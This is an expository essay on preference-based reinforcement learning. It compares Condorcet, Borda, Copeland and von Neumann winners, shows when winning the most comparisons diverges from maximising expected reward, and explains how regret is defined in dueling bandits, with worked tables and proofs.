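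All four definitions agree if each policy always produces the same trajectory and a hidden reward generates the preferences. The policy with the most reward then beats every other policy. Because the link function is increasing, it also does better against each opponent than any other policy does, so it has the highest Borda score. The definitions can disagree when policies have random outcomes.

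### A Condorcet winner that is not the Borda winner

Each entry is the probability that the row policy beats the column policy. In the first example, A narrowly beats both B and C, and B easily beats C.

| | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.90 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.295 |

A is the Condorcet winner, and therefore also the Copeland and von Neumann winner. B is the Borda winner, but only because of its wins over C. Removing C, which loses to both A and B, lowers B's score to 0.49 and leaves A's at 0.51, so A becomes the Borda winner.

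The case for A is that raters choose it over B more often than not. The case for B is that A's lead is tiny (even after 10,000 comparisons of A with B, the standard error would be 0.005, half the lead), while B's advantage over C is large. The strength of the case for B depends on what its 0.9 win rate against C means. If raters discriminate more reliably when the difference in quality is larger, then that win rate shows that B is much better than C. But A is slightly better than B, so A should beat C at least 90% of the time, and it wins only 51%. So if each policy always produces the same trajectory, no hidden reward with an increasing link function can explain this matrix, even though it contains no cycle.

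### A cycle

In the second example, each policy beats one of the others and loses to one.

| | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.50 |

There is no Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie. A is the Borda winner, although C beats it 60% of the time.

To find the von Neumann winner, it helps to replace each probability by a margin, $M(i,j) = 2P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j) - 1$, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here $M(A,B) = 0.8$, $M(B,C) = 0.2$ and $M(C,A) = 0.2$. We look for a mixture that ties with all three policies:

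$$\text{against A:}\quad 0.2\,w_C - 0.8\,w_B = 0,$$
$$\text{against B:}\quad 0.8\,w_A - 0.2\,w_C = 0,$$
$$\text{against C:}\quad 0.2\,w_B - 0.2\,w_A = 0.$$

So $w_C$ is four times each of the other weights, and the von Neumann winner assigns probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to A, B and C. C gets most of the weight, despite being only second by Borda score, because A beats B so heavily that A is a strong reply to any mixture containing much B, and C is the only policy that beats A.

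A group of raters who each rank the three policies consistently could not produce this matrix. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the group's three probabilities would add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so at least one rater in ten would need to have cyclic preferences. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people's preferences were intransitive.

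### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

The proof treats the comparison as a game. One player picks a distribution $w$ over policies, the other picks a distribution $u$, and the first player receives the expected margin,

$$w^{\top} M u = \sum_{i,j} w_i\, M(i,j)\, u_j,$$

which the second player pays. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind it makes no difference who has to commit first:

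$$\max_w \min_u\, w^{\top} M u \;=\; \min_u \max_w\, w^{\top} M u .$$

Call this common number $v$. The game is symmetric, because $M(i,j) = -M(j,i)$ and therefore $w^{\top} M u = -u^{\top} M w$. Substituting this into the left-hand side gives

$$v = \max_w \min_u \big(-u^{\top} M w\big) = -\min_w \max_u\, u^{\top} M w = -v,$$

so $v = 0$. The distribution $w$ that achieves the maximum therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against every opponent, which is the definition of a von Neumann winner. When the matrix is known, finding it is a linear programme: choose non-negative weights that sum to one and satisfy one inequality per policy. As *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes, the time this takes is polynomial in the size of the matrix. That is little comfort for the ten-state process with its $2^{50}$ policies.

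The von Neumann winner also has a connection to ordinary optimality. Fix a von Neumann winner $\pi^\star$ as the opponent, and score each trajectory by its chance of beating a trajectory drawn from $\pi^\star$:

$$s(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi^\star}\big[P(\tau \succ \tau')\big].$$

A policy's expected score is its win probability against $\pi^\star$, which is at most ½. Since $\pi^\star$ itself achieves ½, it is optimal for the reward $s$, even when the preferences are cyclic. But a policy can be optimal for $s$ without being a von Neumann winner. In the second example, A, B and C all tie with the mixture, so each is optimal for $s$, but each loses to one of the others.

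### From voting theory to policies

Voting theorists, who found this solution long before machine learning researchers needed it, call it a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that used only the sign of each margin, so a win by 0.51 counted as much as a win by 0.9. In the second example, his version gives each policy probability 1/3. Peter Fishburn studied the idea in more detail in 1984 and allowed any odd function to be applied to the margins first, including the sign function and the identity function, which leaves the margins unchanged. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, list later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists.

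Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. In their setting, the learner sees information, such as a description of a web user, before it chooses an action. A policy is a rule that maps this information to an action. They treat each policy as a single option in an enormous matrix, where each entry is the expected result of a duel between two policies, averaged over users. Wang and colleagues do the same for episodic decision processes by averaging over trajectories.

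Wang and colleagues also point out that a 2022 paper on preference-based reinforcement learning allows randomised policies, so it may not need the strong assumption it seems to make, that a Condorcet winner exists. Among randomised policies there is always one, called the von Neumann winner, that beats or ties with every other. Whether the existence of a best policy is a real assumption therefore depends on whether policies may be random and whether ties count.

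### The axiomatic case for the von Neumann winner

Many randomised rules pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, so that property alone can't single out the von Neumann winner. Brandl and colleagues single it out with two axioms, considering rules that take voters' rankings and return one or more lotteries over the alternatives.

The first axiom, population-consistency, requires that if a rule returns the same lottery for two groups of voters, it also returns that lottery for the combined group. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. If $w$ has a non-negative expected margin against every alternative in each group, it therefore has one in the combined group too. The axiom also rules out most of Fishburn's variants. For example, a rule that cubes the margins first would play C with probability 0.97 in the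 second example, and it violates population-consistency because the cube of an average is not the average of the cubes.

The second axiom, composition-consistency, is about similar alternatives. Suppose C comes in two versions, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that are adjacent in every voter's ranking. The probabilities of A and B must be the same as if there were only one version, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ must split C's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only alternatives. If most voters prefer $C_1$ to $C_2$, a maximal lottery gives all of C's probability to $C_1$.

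No deterministic rule satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Borda's rule satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Rules that always select the Condorcet winner can satisfy composition-consistency, but without randomisation they violate population-consistency. If lotteries are allowed, only the rule that returns the maximal lotteries satisfies both axioms. Brandl and colleagues present this as one possible resolution of the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Choosing a random voter's favourite, a common randomised rule, fails composition-consistency.

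*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) restates the theorem for finite electorates and checks which of its background conditions are necessary. One condition requires that if the rule returns several lotteries, adding some suitable voter leaves only one of them. Without it, a rule that returns every possible lottery would satisfy all the other conditions. Another requires that a lone voter who prefers $x$ to $y$ does not get $y$ for certain, which rules out reversing everyone's preferences. It is an open question whether the theorem needs the condition that copying the whole electorate changes nothing. The theorem does need an infinite supply of potential alternatives, and Brandl and Brandt give counterexamples for finite supplies.

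The axioms seem reasonable for policies. If the same randomised policy is best for two groups of raters, it would be strange to abandon it when the groups are pooled. But the uniqueness theorem assumes that every voter has a consistent ranking, and no group of such voters can produce the second matrix. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries still satisfy both axioms when individual preferences are intransitive. This doesn't show that no other rule satisfies them, so the axiomatic case for maximal lotteries is less complete for raters with intransitive preferences.

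### How often do the winners coincide?

In principle, the von Neumann winner can exclude the policy that wins under both scoring rules. Dudík and colleagues give a preference matrix for five options in which the fourth is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner plays each of the first three options with probability 1/3 and never plays the fourth, which loses to the first option 75% of the time.

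Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, measured how often this happens in practice using 136 simple search rankers, each of which orders documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. They ran 400,000 simulated comparisons for each pair of rankers. Each comparison merged the two rankings into one list, showed it to a simulated user, and used the clicks to decide which ranker had done better. The simulated users' click probabilities were based on experts' judgements of how relevant documents are to queries, taken from Microsoft's MSLR dataset. The result was a 136 × 136 matrix of win probabilities. The researchers then drew 10,000 random sets of $K$ rankers for each size $K$ up to 136 and found the winners in each set.

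Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as the number of rankers grew. The Copeland and von Neumann winners overlapped in 99.94% of the matrices, the von Neumann and Borda winners in 77.66%, and the Copeland and Borda winners in 51.49%. Since a von Neumann winner is a distribution, Zoghi and colleagues counted an overlap whenever it gave the other winner any positive probability. This generous standard probably explains part of why the von Neumann winner overlaps with the Borda winner more often than the Copeland winner does.

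I would not put much weight on the exact percentages. All the samples come from one matrix, and the larger samples are nearly identical (at $K = 136$, all 10,000 are the same). The results also depend on the click model, which simulated users who were researching a broad topic and tended to keep reading after they found a good document. With either of the two other standard click models, the full set of 136 rankers has a Condorcet winner, so the Copeland and von Neumann winners would necessarily agree at that size. The experiment also covers only one-step choices among rankers, so the results may not carry over well to policies in a long decision process. Still, the data suggest that choosing between Borda and the other rules can matter a great deal even when choosing between Copeland and von Neumann hardly matters.

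### Objections and replies

**Dependence on the list.** The Borda and Copeland winners can change when someone adds a copy of an existing policy. In the second example, adding one copy of C makes B the only Copeland winner, because B now has two wins and every other policy has one. Listing C five times makes B the Borda winner too, with a score of 0.517, although B originally had the lowest score. Dudík and colleagues consider this a major drawback because a large class of policies may contain many duplicates. Duplicates are unavoidable in a decision process because two policies that differ only in states they never reach behave identically.

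A defender of Borda can reply that we should fix a meaningful distribution of opponents, such as the systems that users currently choose between, rather than use an arbitrary list. The average win probability against that distribution is then a sensible thing to maximise, and duplicates no longer matter. A defender of Copeland can merge policies that behave identically, but this doesn't help with policies that are almost identical.

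Adding copies of a policy does not affect the von Neumann winner, except that the policy's probability may be divided among them. Removing a policy that has zero probability in the von Neumann winner does not affect it either, but removing one with positive probability can change it greatly. If we delete B from the second example, C becomes the Condorcet winner, although B had a probability of only 1/6. A Condorcet winner keeps its status when other policies are deleted, since it still beats all those that remain, but loses it if we add a single policy that beats it.

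**Randomisation.** Whichever policy the von Neumann winner draws in the second example, another policy beats it at least 60% of the time. The von Neumann winner is guaranteed to win at least half of comparisons only on average over the draws. But every fixed choice has a worse guarantee, since a well-chosen opponent can beat A or C in 60% of comparisons and B in 90%.

The case for a lottery is more convincing when the choice recurs often. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial for electing a US president, but think it suits a group of colleagues who choose a lunch place every day. Over many repetitions, people experience the average outcome. The argument therefore applies better to a policy that runs for thousands of episodes than to a single irreversible decision.

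The best policy may also need little randomness. In the search data, Dudík and colleagues found no von Neumann winner that used more than five rankers, and most used one or three. Brandl and colleagues note that most real political elections seem to have a Condorcet winner, which makes randomness unnecessary. I think elections are a poor guide here because they have few candidates. In one simulation that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50, and a decision process can have vastly more policies than that.

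If two policies are exactly tied and beat every other policy, neither is a Condorcet winner, and any mixture of the two is a von Neumann winner. Such ties are rarely a problem in voting. Brandl and Brandt note that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd. Zoghi and colleagues assume that ties don't occur at all, because two complex search rankers are unlikely to be exactly equal. This assumption is less plausible for policies, since duplicates tie exactly. Ties between duplicates are harmless for the von Neumann winner, because the learner can play either one, but they can change the Copeland winner, depending on whether a tie counts as a win, a loss or neither.

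Near-ties cause a related problem. If A's win probability against B in the first example were 0.49 instead of 0.51, the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winners would all switch from A to B, while the Borda scores would barely move. A learner that estimates these probabilities from a limited number of comparisons could easily get an estimate on the wrong side of ½. But the mistake would be small in terms of win probability, because a learner that wrongly played A would still win at least 49% of its comparisons against any opponent.

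## Does the policy that wins most comparisons also earn the most reward?

When a hidden reward generates the preferences and each policy always produces a single fixed trajectory, the policy with the most reward also wins the most comparisons. If chance affects what happens in an episode, a different policy can win the most comparisons, even if every trajectory has a definite reward and the rater never makes a mistake.

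### A rare large reward

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A risky policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while a steady policy earns 0.01 every time. The risky policy's value is 0.1, ten times that of the steady policy. But if a rater compares one trajectory from each and always picks the one with more reward, the risky policy wins only when it earns 1, which is 10% of the time. The rater's answers show which trajectory was better but not by how much, so a lead of 0.99 counts the same as a lead of 0.01.

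Noisy raters give larger leads more weight. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model with scale $\eta$, the risky policy wins with probability

$$0.1\,\sigma(0.99\eta) + 0.9\,\sigma(-0.01\eta).$$

| Scale η | Probability that the risky policy wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.521 |
| 4 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.528 |
| 22.3 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.342 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |

At $\eta = 1$, raters can hardly tell 0.01 from 0, but they pick 1 over 0.01 about 73% of the time, so the rare successes outweigh the many losses by 0.01. As $\eta$ grows, raters come to pick the large reward almost every time and have little room to improve, but they keep getting better at spotting the small difference. From about $\eta = 4$ onwards, the risky policy therefore wins fewer comparisons as raters get sharper.

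It falls below one half when $0.9\,\sigma(-0.01\eta) = 0.4$, since the other term is by then almost 0.1. This gives $e^{0.01\eta} = 5/4$, or $\eta = 100 \ln 1.25 \approx 22.3$. At that scale, raters pick 0.01 over 0 only five times in nine, so the conflict doesn't require raters to judge small differences almost perfectly.

A policy that occasionally causes a disaster can also win most comparisons while earning less reward on average. When the coffee robot pushes through a crowd instead of waiting, it scalds somebody one time in ten. A noiseless rater who compares one trajectory of pushing with one of waiting prefers pushing 90% of the time, whether the penalty for a scalding is one unit of reward or a thousand. But waiting earns more reward on average once the penalty exceeds 18.

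### Cycles created by chance

Xu and colleagues also prove, in their Proposition 1, that noiseless comparisons of trajectories can produce a cycle among policies. Suppose that policies X, Y and Z each earn one of three rewards with equal probability:

- X earns 2, 4 or 9, with a mean of 5.
- Y earns 1, 6 or 8, with a mean of 5.
- Z earns 3, 5 or 7.5, with a mean of about 5.17.

When X meets Y, there are nine equally likely pairs of rewards. X wins the three pairs in which it earns 9, and the two in which it earns 2 or 4 and Y earns 1, so it wins with probability 5/9. By the same count, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. Z has the highest value, but it loses to Y more often than it wins.

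The example is adapted from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which modelled its version on the nontransitive dice that Martin Gardner described in 1970. In that version Z earns 7 instead of 7.5, so all three means are equal. Raising the 7 to 7.5 changes Z's value but no comparison, because no other reward lies between them. Raising X's 9 to 900 would also change no comparison, but it would raise X's value to 302.

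The earlier cycle among three deliveries arose because colleagues disagreed. Here a single rater ranks every trajectory by its reward, and the cycle comes entirely from chance. Ruling out a hidden reward therefore requires a cycle among the trajectories themselves, not just among policies.

### When the two agree

**Deterministic transitions.** If the environment involves no chance, a deterministic policy produces only one trajectory, so of two such policies, the one with more reward wins most comparisons. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds even if raters pick the better trajectory with the same probability however large the difference in reward. A policy that chooses actions at random can recreate the risky policy even in a deterministic environment, but the best deterministic policy is still best because no randomised policy can produce a trajectory with more reward.

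The policy that wins most comparisons may not earn the most reward if the learner can't freely choose the best trajectory. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20 and Bradley-Terry raters with $\eta = 1$. The learner may randomise, but must give the worst response exactly twice as often as the best. Mixing those two responses earns 0.73 on average, more than the middle response earns, yet the middle response beats the mixture in 50.5% of comparisons. The restriction ties a good outcome to a bad one, as chance does in the risky policy. Something similar could happen to a language model with limited capacity if it can greatly improve a tenth of its answers only by making the rest slightly worse.

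**A linear link function.** Suppose that the probability of preferring a trajectory rises in a straight line with the difference in reward:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \tfrac12 + C\big(r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big).$$

Averaging both sides over the trajectories of two policies gives

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \tfrac12 + C\big(V^{\pi} - V^{\pi'}\big),$$

so the policy with more value always wins more than half the time, however random its outcomes. With $C = ½$, the largest slope possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the risky policy beats the steady one 54.5% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) states the corresponding result for interaction that never ends. If the strength of preference between two state-action pairs equals their difference in reward, a policy is optimal for the average preference exactly when it is optimal for the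 average reward.

No other continuous link function guarantees agreement. To see why, take a gamble that comes out $a$ ahead of some sure reward with probability $b/(a+b)$, and $b$ behind it with probability $a/(a+b)$. The gamble and the sure reward have the same value, so the gamble has to win exactly half the time. (If it won more or less often, a slight change to the sure reward would make the policy with less value win.) Writing $g(x) = \sigma(x) - ½$, this requires $b\,g(a) = a\,g(b)$, or

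$$\frac{g(a)}{a} = \frac{g(b)}{b} \quad \text{for all } a, b > 0,$$

which makes $g$ a straight line through zero.

Real raters' preference probabilities can be linear in the difference in reward only over a limited range. If hot coffee beats lukewarm 80% of the time and lukewarm beats cold 80% of the time, a linear link would require hot to beat cold 110% of the time. But the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when Bradley-Terry raters find all the trajectories hard to tell apart, their preferences between policies nearly match the ranking by value. This is why the risky policy wins at $\eta = 1$. However, each comparison then gives very little information about which trajectory is better.

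**Assuming agreement directly.** Xu and colleagues base their algorithms on a weaker condition, which they call Assumption 1. Write $P_s(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the win probability when both policies start from state $s$. There must be a constant $C_0 > 0$ such that, whenever $\pi$ has more value than $\pi'$ from $s$,

$$P_s(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \ge C_0\big(V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi'}(s)\big).$$

The policy with the highest value is therefore the Condorcet winner, if no other policy ties with it. The linear link satisfies the condition with $C_0 = C$. Xu and colleagues write that the condition also holds under the Bradley-Terry model. It does if raters compare the values of two policies directly, but not if they judge one trajectory from each. The risky policy is a counterexample for every $\eta$ above 22.3.

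In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020), three of the four referees doubted that the assumptions were realistic, and one thought it clear that real people would violate Assumption 1. The same referee pointed out that a von Neumann winner exists even when there is a cycle, and argued that cycles justify such a strong assumption only if the von Neumann winner would have poor value.

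How much reward is lost by choosing the policy that wins most comparisons depends on the problem. In the cycle that Xu and colleagues construct to prove Proposition 1, the three policies have values of 0.3, 0.208 and 0.02. The 0.208 policy beats the 0.3 policy in 52% of comparisons, the 0.02 policy beats the 0.208 policy in 80%, and the 0.3 policy beats the 0.02 policy in 60%. The von Neumann winner plays them with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05, which gives a value of 0.265, 12% less than the best policy. But with noiseless raters, the von Neumann winner between the risky and steady policies always plays the steady one, which gives up 90% of the attainable value. If the steady policy earned 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the loss would be 99.9%. The referee's condition is therefore met in some problems, and the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

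Violations may still be uncommon in practice. Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm on randomly generated decision processes with simulated Bradley-Terry raters, including some with $\eta = 1{,}000$. Assumption 1 is not guaranteed to hold there, but the algorithm found much better policies than two earlier methods. This is weak evidence, because the randomly generated transitions usually put most of the probability on a single next state, which makes the environments nearly deterministic.

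### Comparing batches of trajectories

Another way to restore agreement is to change the question raters answer. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, show the rater a batch of $M$ trajectories from each side and ask which batch has the higher average reward.

Suppose a noiseless rater compares batches of trajectories from the risky and steady policies by their average reward. The steady batch always averages 0.01. With seven trajectories per side, a single success gives the risky batch an average of at least 1/7, so the risky policy loses only if all seven attempts fail. The probability of that is $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$, so the risky policy wins 52.2% of the time. It would win only 46.9% of the time with six trajectories per side, and 87.8% with twenty. For X, Y and Z, batches of two are enough to break the cycle. Z then beats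 Y with probability 42/81 and X with probability 41/81, counting a tie as half a win.

Zhang and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that a large enough batch always makes the optimal action the Condorcet winner. The required size is of order $D^2/\Delta^2$, where rewards lie between 0 and $D$, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between an optimal action and any other. The averages settle down around the true values as the batch grows. More precisely, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, limits the probability that the better side fails to come out ahead to

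$$e^{-M\Delta^2/D^2},$$

which is below one half once $M$ exceeds $0.69\,D^2/\Delta^2$. For the risky and steady policies, $D = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.09$, so 86 trajectories per side are certain to be enough. Seven already suffice because the bound has to cover the worst distribution of rewards with that range and gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of batch size in a small simulation. One action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and less than 1 otherwise, and the other always gives 1. The first has the higher expected reward, but it wins only 19% of comparisons with batches of two and 34% with batches of four. Their algorithm chose the wrong action with those batch sizes and the optimal one with larger batches. As the batches grew, the number of episodes it needed first fell, because the comparison results became clearer, and then rose, because each comparison uses $2M$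 episodes.

Batches also help when raters are noisy. If the rater applies the logistic link to the difference between the two averages, the win probability approaches $\sigma(\eta(V^{\pi} - V^{\pi'}))$ as $M$ grows. The claim that Bradley-Terry raters satisfy Assumption 1 holds in that limit.

The weakness of comparing batches is that it relies on the rater to average the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging batches of moderate size should not be much harder than judging single trajectories, but their raters were simulated. A person who watches one great success and six failures has to decide whether the success makes up for the failures. If the person instead counts how many attempts went better than the steady policy's, the risky policy loses again.

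### Which target is right?

Researchers disagree about whether a learner should maximise expected reward or the probability of being preferred. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the optimal policy by expected trajectory reward, as Xu and colleagues do. Munos and colleagues instead seek the von Neumann winner, the policy with the highest win probability against its strongest opponent. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describe both approaches. *Preference learning made easy: Everything should be understood through win rate* (2025) favours win rate, but finds that different objectives based on it can lead to substantially different policies.

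Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that $\tau$ beats $\tau'$ is $\eta(r(\tau) - r(\tau'))$. Averaging these log-odds over the trajectories of $\pi$ and $\pi'$ gives $\eta(V^{\pi} - V^{\pi'})$, which ranks policies by value, whereas averaging the probabilities gives the win probability. Log-odds are unbounded, but probabilities must lie between zero and one, so a very large success or disaster has a limited effect on the win probability.

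The argument for expected reward is that if a hidden reward measures how good the outcomes are, comparisons are only a means of learning about it, and winning them has no value in itself. A target based on win probability ignores how severe rare disasters are. It also depends on how attentive the raters are. When $\eta$ rises from 10 to 100, the preferred policy changes from risky to steady, although the policies and rewards stay the same.

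One argument for win probability is that it remains meaningful when there is no hidden reward. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three types of people and three responses. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent, and together they produce a cycle in which each response beats another about two-thirds of the time. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, the policy that maximises a fitted Bradley-Terry reward always gives one particular response. If that type is slightly more common, the policy always gives a different one. The von Neumann winner gives each response with probability close to 1/3 in both cases. But this stability comes from the cycle. With only two responses, the von Neumann winner also switches abruptly when the win probability crosses one half.

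Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which both responses come from the same distribution, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives each response its true average win probability against that distribution. Ranking responses by fitted reward is therefore the same as ranking them by this average, which is much like a Borda score. The fitted reward differences depend on the data distribution unless the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same criticism using a cycle of three options. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a dataset that compares only A with B and B with C produces a reward that ranks A highest and C lowest.

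These two arguments are strong when no reward explains the preferences, but they don't show that win probability is the better target when one does. Wang and colleagues use expected reward if a hidden reward exists and the von Neumann winner otherwise. Even with a hidden reward, win probability may be what matters in some applications. If each customer tries two services once and stays with the one that did better, the steady policy would attract 90% of discerning customers.

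The case for maximising expected reward also has a gap. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies maximising an expectation only if the numbers reflect people's choices between gambles, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward reflects how reliably raters tell two outcomes apart. Suppose raters prefer hot coffee to lukewarm 73% of the time, and lukewarm to cold 73% of the time. The fitted rewards are then equally spaced, which implies that lukewarm coffee is exactly as good as an even chance of hot or cold. But the same people might choose lukewarm coffee even over a 60% chance of hot and a 40% chance of cold. Asking them to choose between such gambles, or between batches of trajectories that contain the outcomes in those proportions, would show whether they want the robot to maximise the expected value of the fitted reward.

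## How is regret defined when there is no reward to measure it in?

A learner has to run worse policies before it finds the best one, and regret is the total shortfall from running them. Defining regret requires a benchmark policy and a unit for the shortfall. With a reward, the benchmark is the policy with the highest value and the unit is reward. With only comparisons, researchers use several benchmarks and units, and a learner can have zero regret under one definition while its regret under another grows every round.

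Researchers usually try to prove a sublinear regret bound, one that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $K$, as $\sqrt{K}$ does. The average shortfall per round then tends to zero, but what this guarantees depends on the benchmark.

### Why both policies count

In round $k$ the learner runs two policies, $\pi_k$ and $\pi'_k$, and sees which of the two trajectories the rater prefers. If regret counted only the first policy, the learner could always put its favourite there and try out terrible policies in second place at no cost. The usual definitions therefore count both. With a hidden reward, Pacchiano and colleagues average the two shortfalls:

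$$R_{\text{reward}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac12\Big[\big(V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\pi_k}\big) + \big(V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\pi'_k}\big)\Big].$$

The benchmark is the policy with the highest value, and a sublinear regret bound means that the learner's policies approach that value on average. If the coffee robot tries both routes every morning, the corridor has a regret of 0 and the courtyard 0.6, so the robot's average regret is 0.3 per round.

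Regret stops growing only when both policies are optimal. In a dueling bandit with a single best arm, this means comparing that arm with itself, which gives no information. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, playing the best arm improves the estimate of its reward. A decision process with random outcomes lies between these cases, because two runs down the corridor may produce one hot coffee and one cold one, and the rater's preference between them still helps the learner estimate the reward.

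Some algorithms need only one new policy per round. Wang and colleagues give one that compares each new trajectory with a single trajectory stored at the start. Their regret bound counts one policy per round and leaves out the extra episodes that the algorithm runs to learn the transition probabilities.

### Strong and weak regret

Suppose that there is a Condorcet winner, $c$. Its lead over a policy $\pi$ is $P(c \succ \pi) - ½$, which is zero when $\pi$ is $c$ itself. There are two common ways to combine its leads over the two policies in a round:

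$$R_{\text{strong}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\big(P(c \succ \pi_k) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(P(c \succ \pi'_k) - \tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

$$R_{\text{weak}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\Big\{P(c \succ \pi_k) - \tfrac12,\; P(c \succ \pi'_k) - \tfrac12\Big\}.$$

The master's thesis *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) traces the terms "strong regret" and "weak regret" to *The K-armed dueling bandits problem*. Strong regret reflects how many users would choose the best option over one drawn at random from the pair being compared, while weak regret reflects how many would choose it over the better of the two.

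The choice between strong and weak regret depends on whether anyone has to receive the worse option. Strong regret suits a clinical trial that gives one treatment to each of two patients, because both outcomes matter. Weak regret suits a website that offers a viewer two films if the viewer watches the better one, since the other film then does little harm.

A sublinear bound on strong regret means that, on average, the Condorcet winner beats the learner's policies barely more than half the time, but other policies may still beat them easily. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, a learner that always compares C with itself has a strong regret of only 0.02 per round, even though B beats C with probability 0.9.

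A sublinear bound on weak regret guarantees only that at least one policy in each pair is usually close to the Condorcet winner by this measure, without identifying which one. A learner that compares the Condorcet winner with the worst policy in every round has no weak regret. Once every pair includes the Condorcet winner, the learner can explore with the other policy without adding weak regret, which is why some algorithms can keep their expected weak regret below a constant however long they run.

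### A proof that reward regret and preference regret agree

If a hidden reward exists, regret can be measured either in reward or in win probability. Pacchiano and colleagues define preference regret as

$$R_{\text{pref}}(K) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac12\Big[P(\pi \succ \pi_k) + P(\pi \succ \pi'_k) - 1\Big],$$

and prove that it agrees with reward regret up to constant factors. They use the logistic link with $\eta = 1$ and define the win probability between two policies by applying the link to the difference in value:

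$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sigma\big(V^{\pi} - V^{\pi'}\big).$$

The proof first shows that both kinds of regret have the same benchmark. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the policy with the highest value, $\pi^\star$, is at least as likely as any other policy to beat any given opponent. It therefore achieves the maximum in the definition of preference regret, whatever the learner plays.

It remains to compare the shortfalls. Let $x = V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\pi}$ be the shortfall in value of some policy $\pi$, and suppose that $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The corresponding shortfall in win probability is

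$$\sigma(x) - \tfrac12 = \frac{e^x - 1}{2(e^x + 1)}.$$

For the lower bound, $e^x - 1$ is at least $x$ and $e^x + 1$ is at most $e + 1$. For the upper bound, $e^x - 1$ is at most $2x$ and $e^x + 1$ is at least 2. Hence

$$\frac{x}{2(e+1)} \le \sigma(x) - \tfrac12 \le \frac{x}{2}.$$

Applying this to both policies in each round and adding up gives

$$\frac{R_{\text{reward}}(K)}{2(e+1)} \le R_{\text{pref}}(K) \le \frac{R_{\text{reward}}(K)}{2},$$

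so if either kind of regret is sublinear, the other is too.

The agreement is closer than these constants suggest. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the shortfall in win probability lies between 0.231$x$ and 0.25$x$. The proof also has a small gap, because it covers differences in value only up to 1, while the paper's assumptions allow differences up to 2. The result still holds, because the shortfall at $x = 2$ is 0.381, above the 0.269 that the lower bound requires, and the logistic curve is concave for positive $x$, so the bound also holds for every smaller difference.

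The constant matters more when the range of reward is larger. In a 100-step episode with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, two policies can differ in value by 100, but the shortfall in win probability cannot exceed ½. Reward regret can then be 200 times preference regret, compared with about four times when all the differences are small.

### What fails when raters compare sampled trajectories

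The proof applies the link to average rewards, although the raters in the same paper judge individual trajectories. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the verdicts on sampled trajectories. With that definition, reward regret and preference regret may be measured against different policies.

The earlier risky policy has a 10% chance of earning 1, and the steady policy always earns 0.01. If $\eta = 100$, applying the link to the difference in their values, 0.09, gives the risky policy a win probability of 0.9999, but it wins only 34.2% of comparisons between sampled trajectories. If these are the only two policies and preference regret is measured by sampled trajectories, a learner that always runs the steady policy has no preference regret but a reward regret of 0.09 per round. Always running the risky policy gives no reward regret but a preference regret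 of 0.158 per round. Either kind of regret can therefore grow linearly while the other stays at zero.

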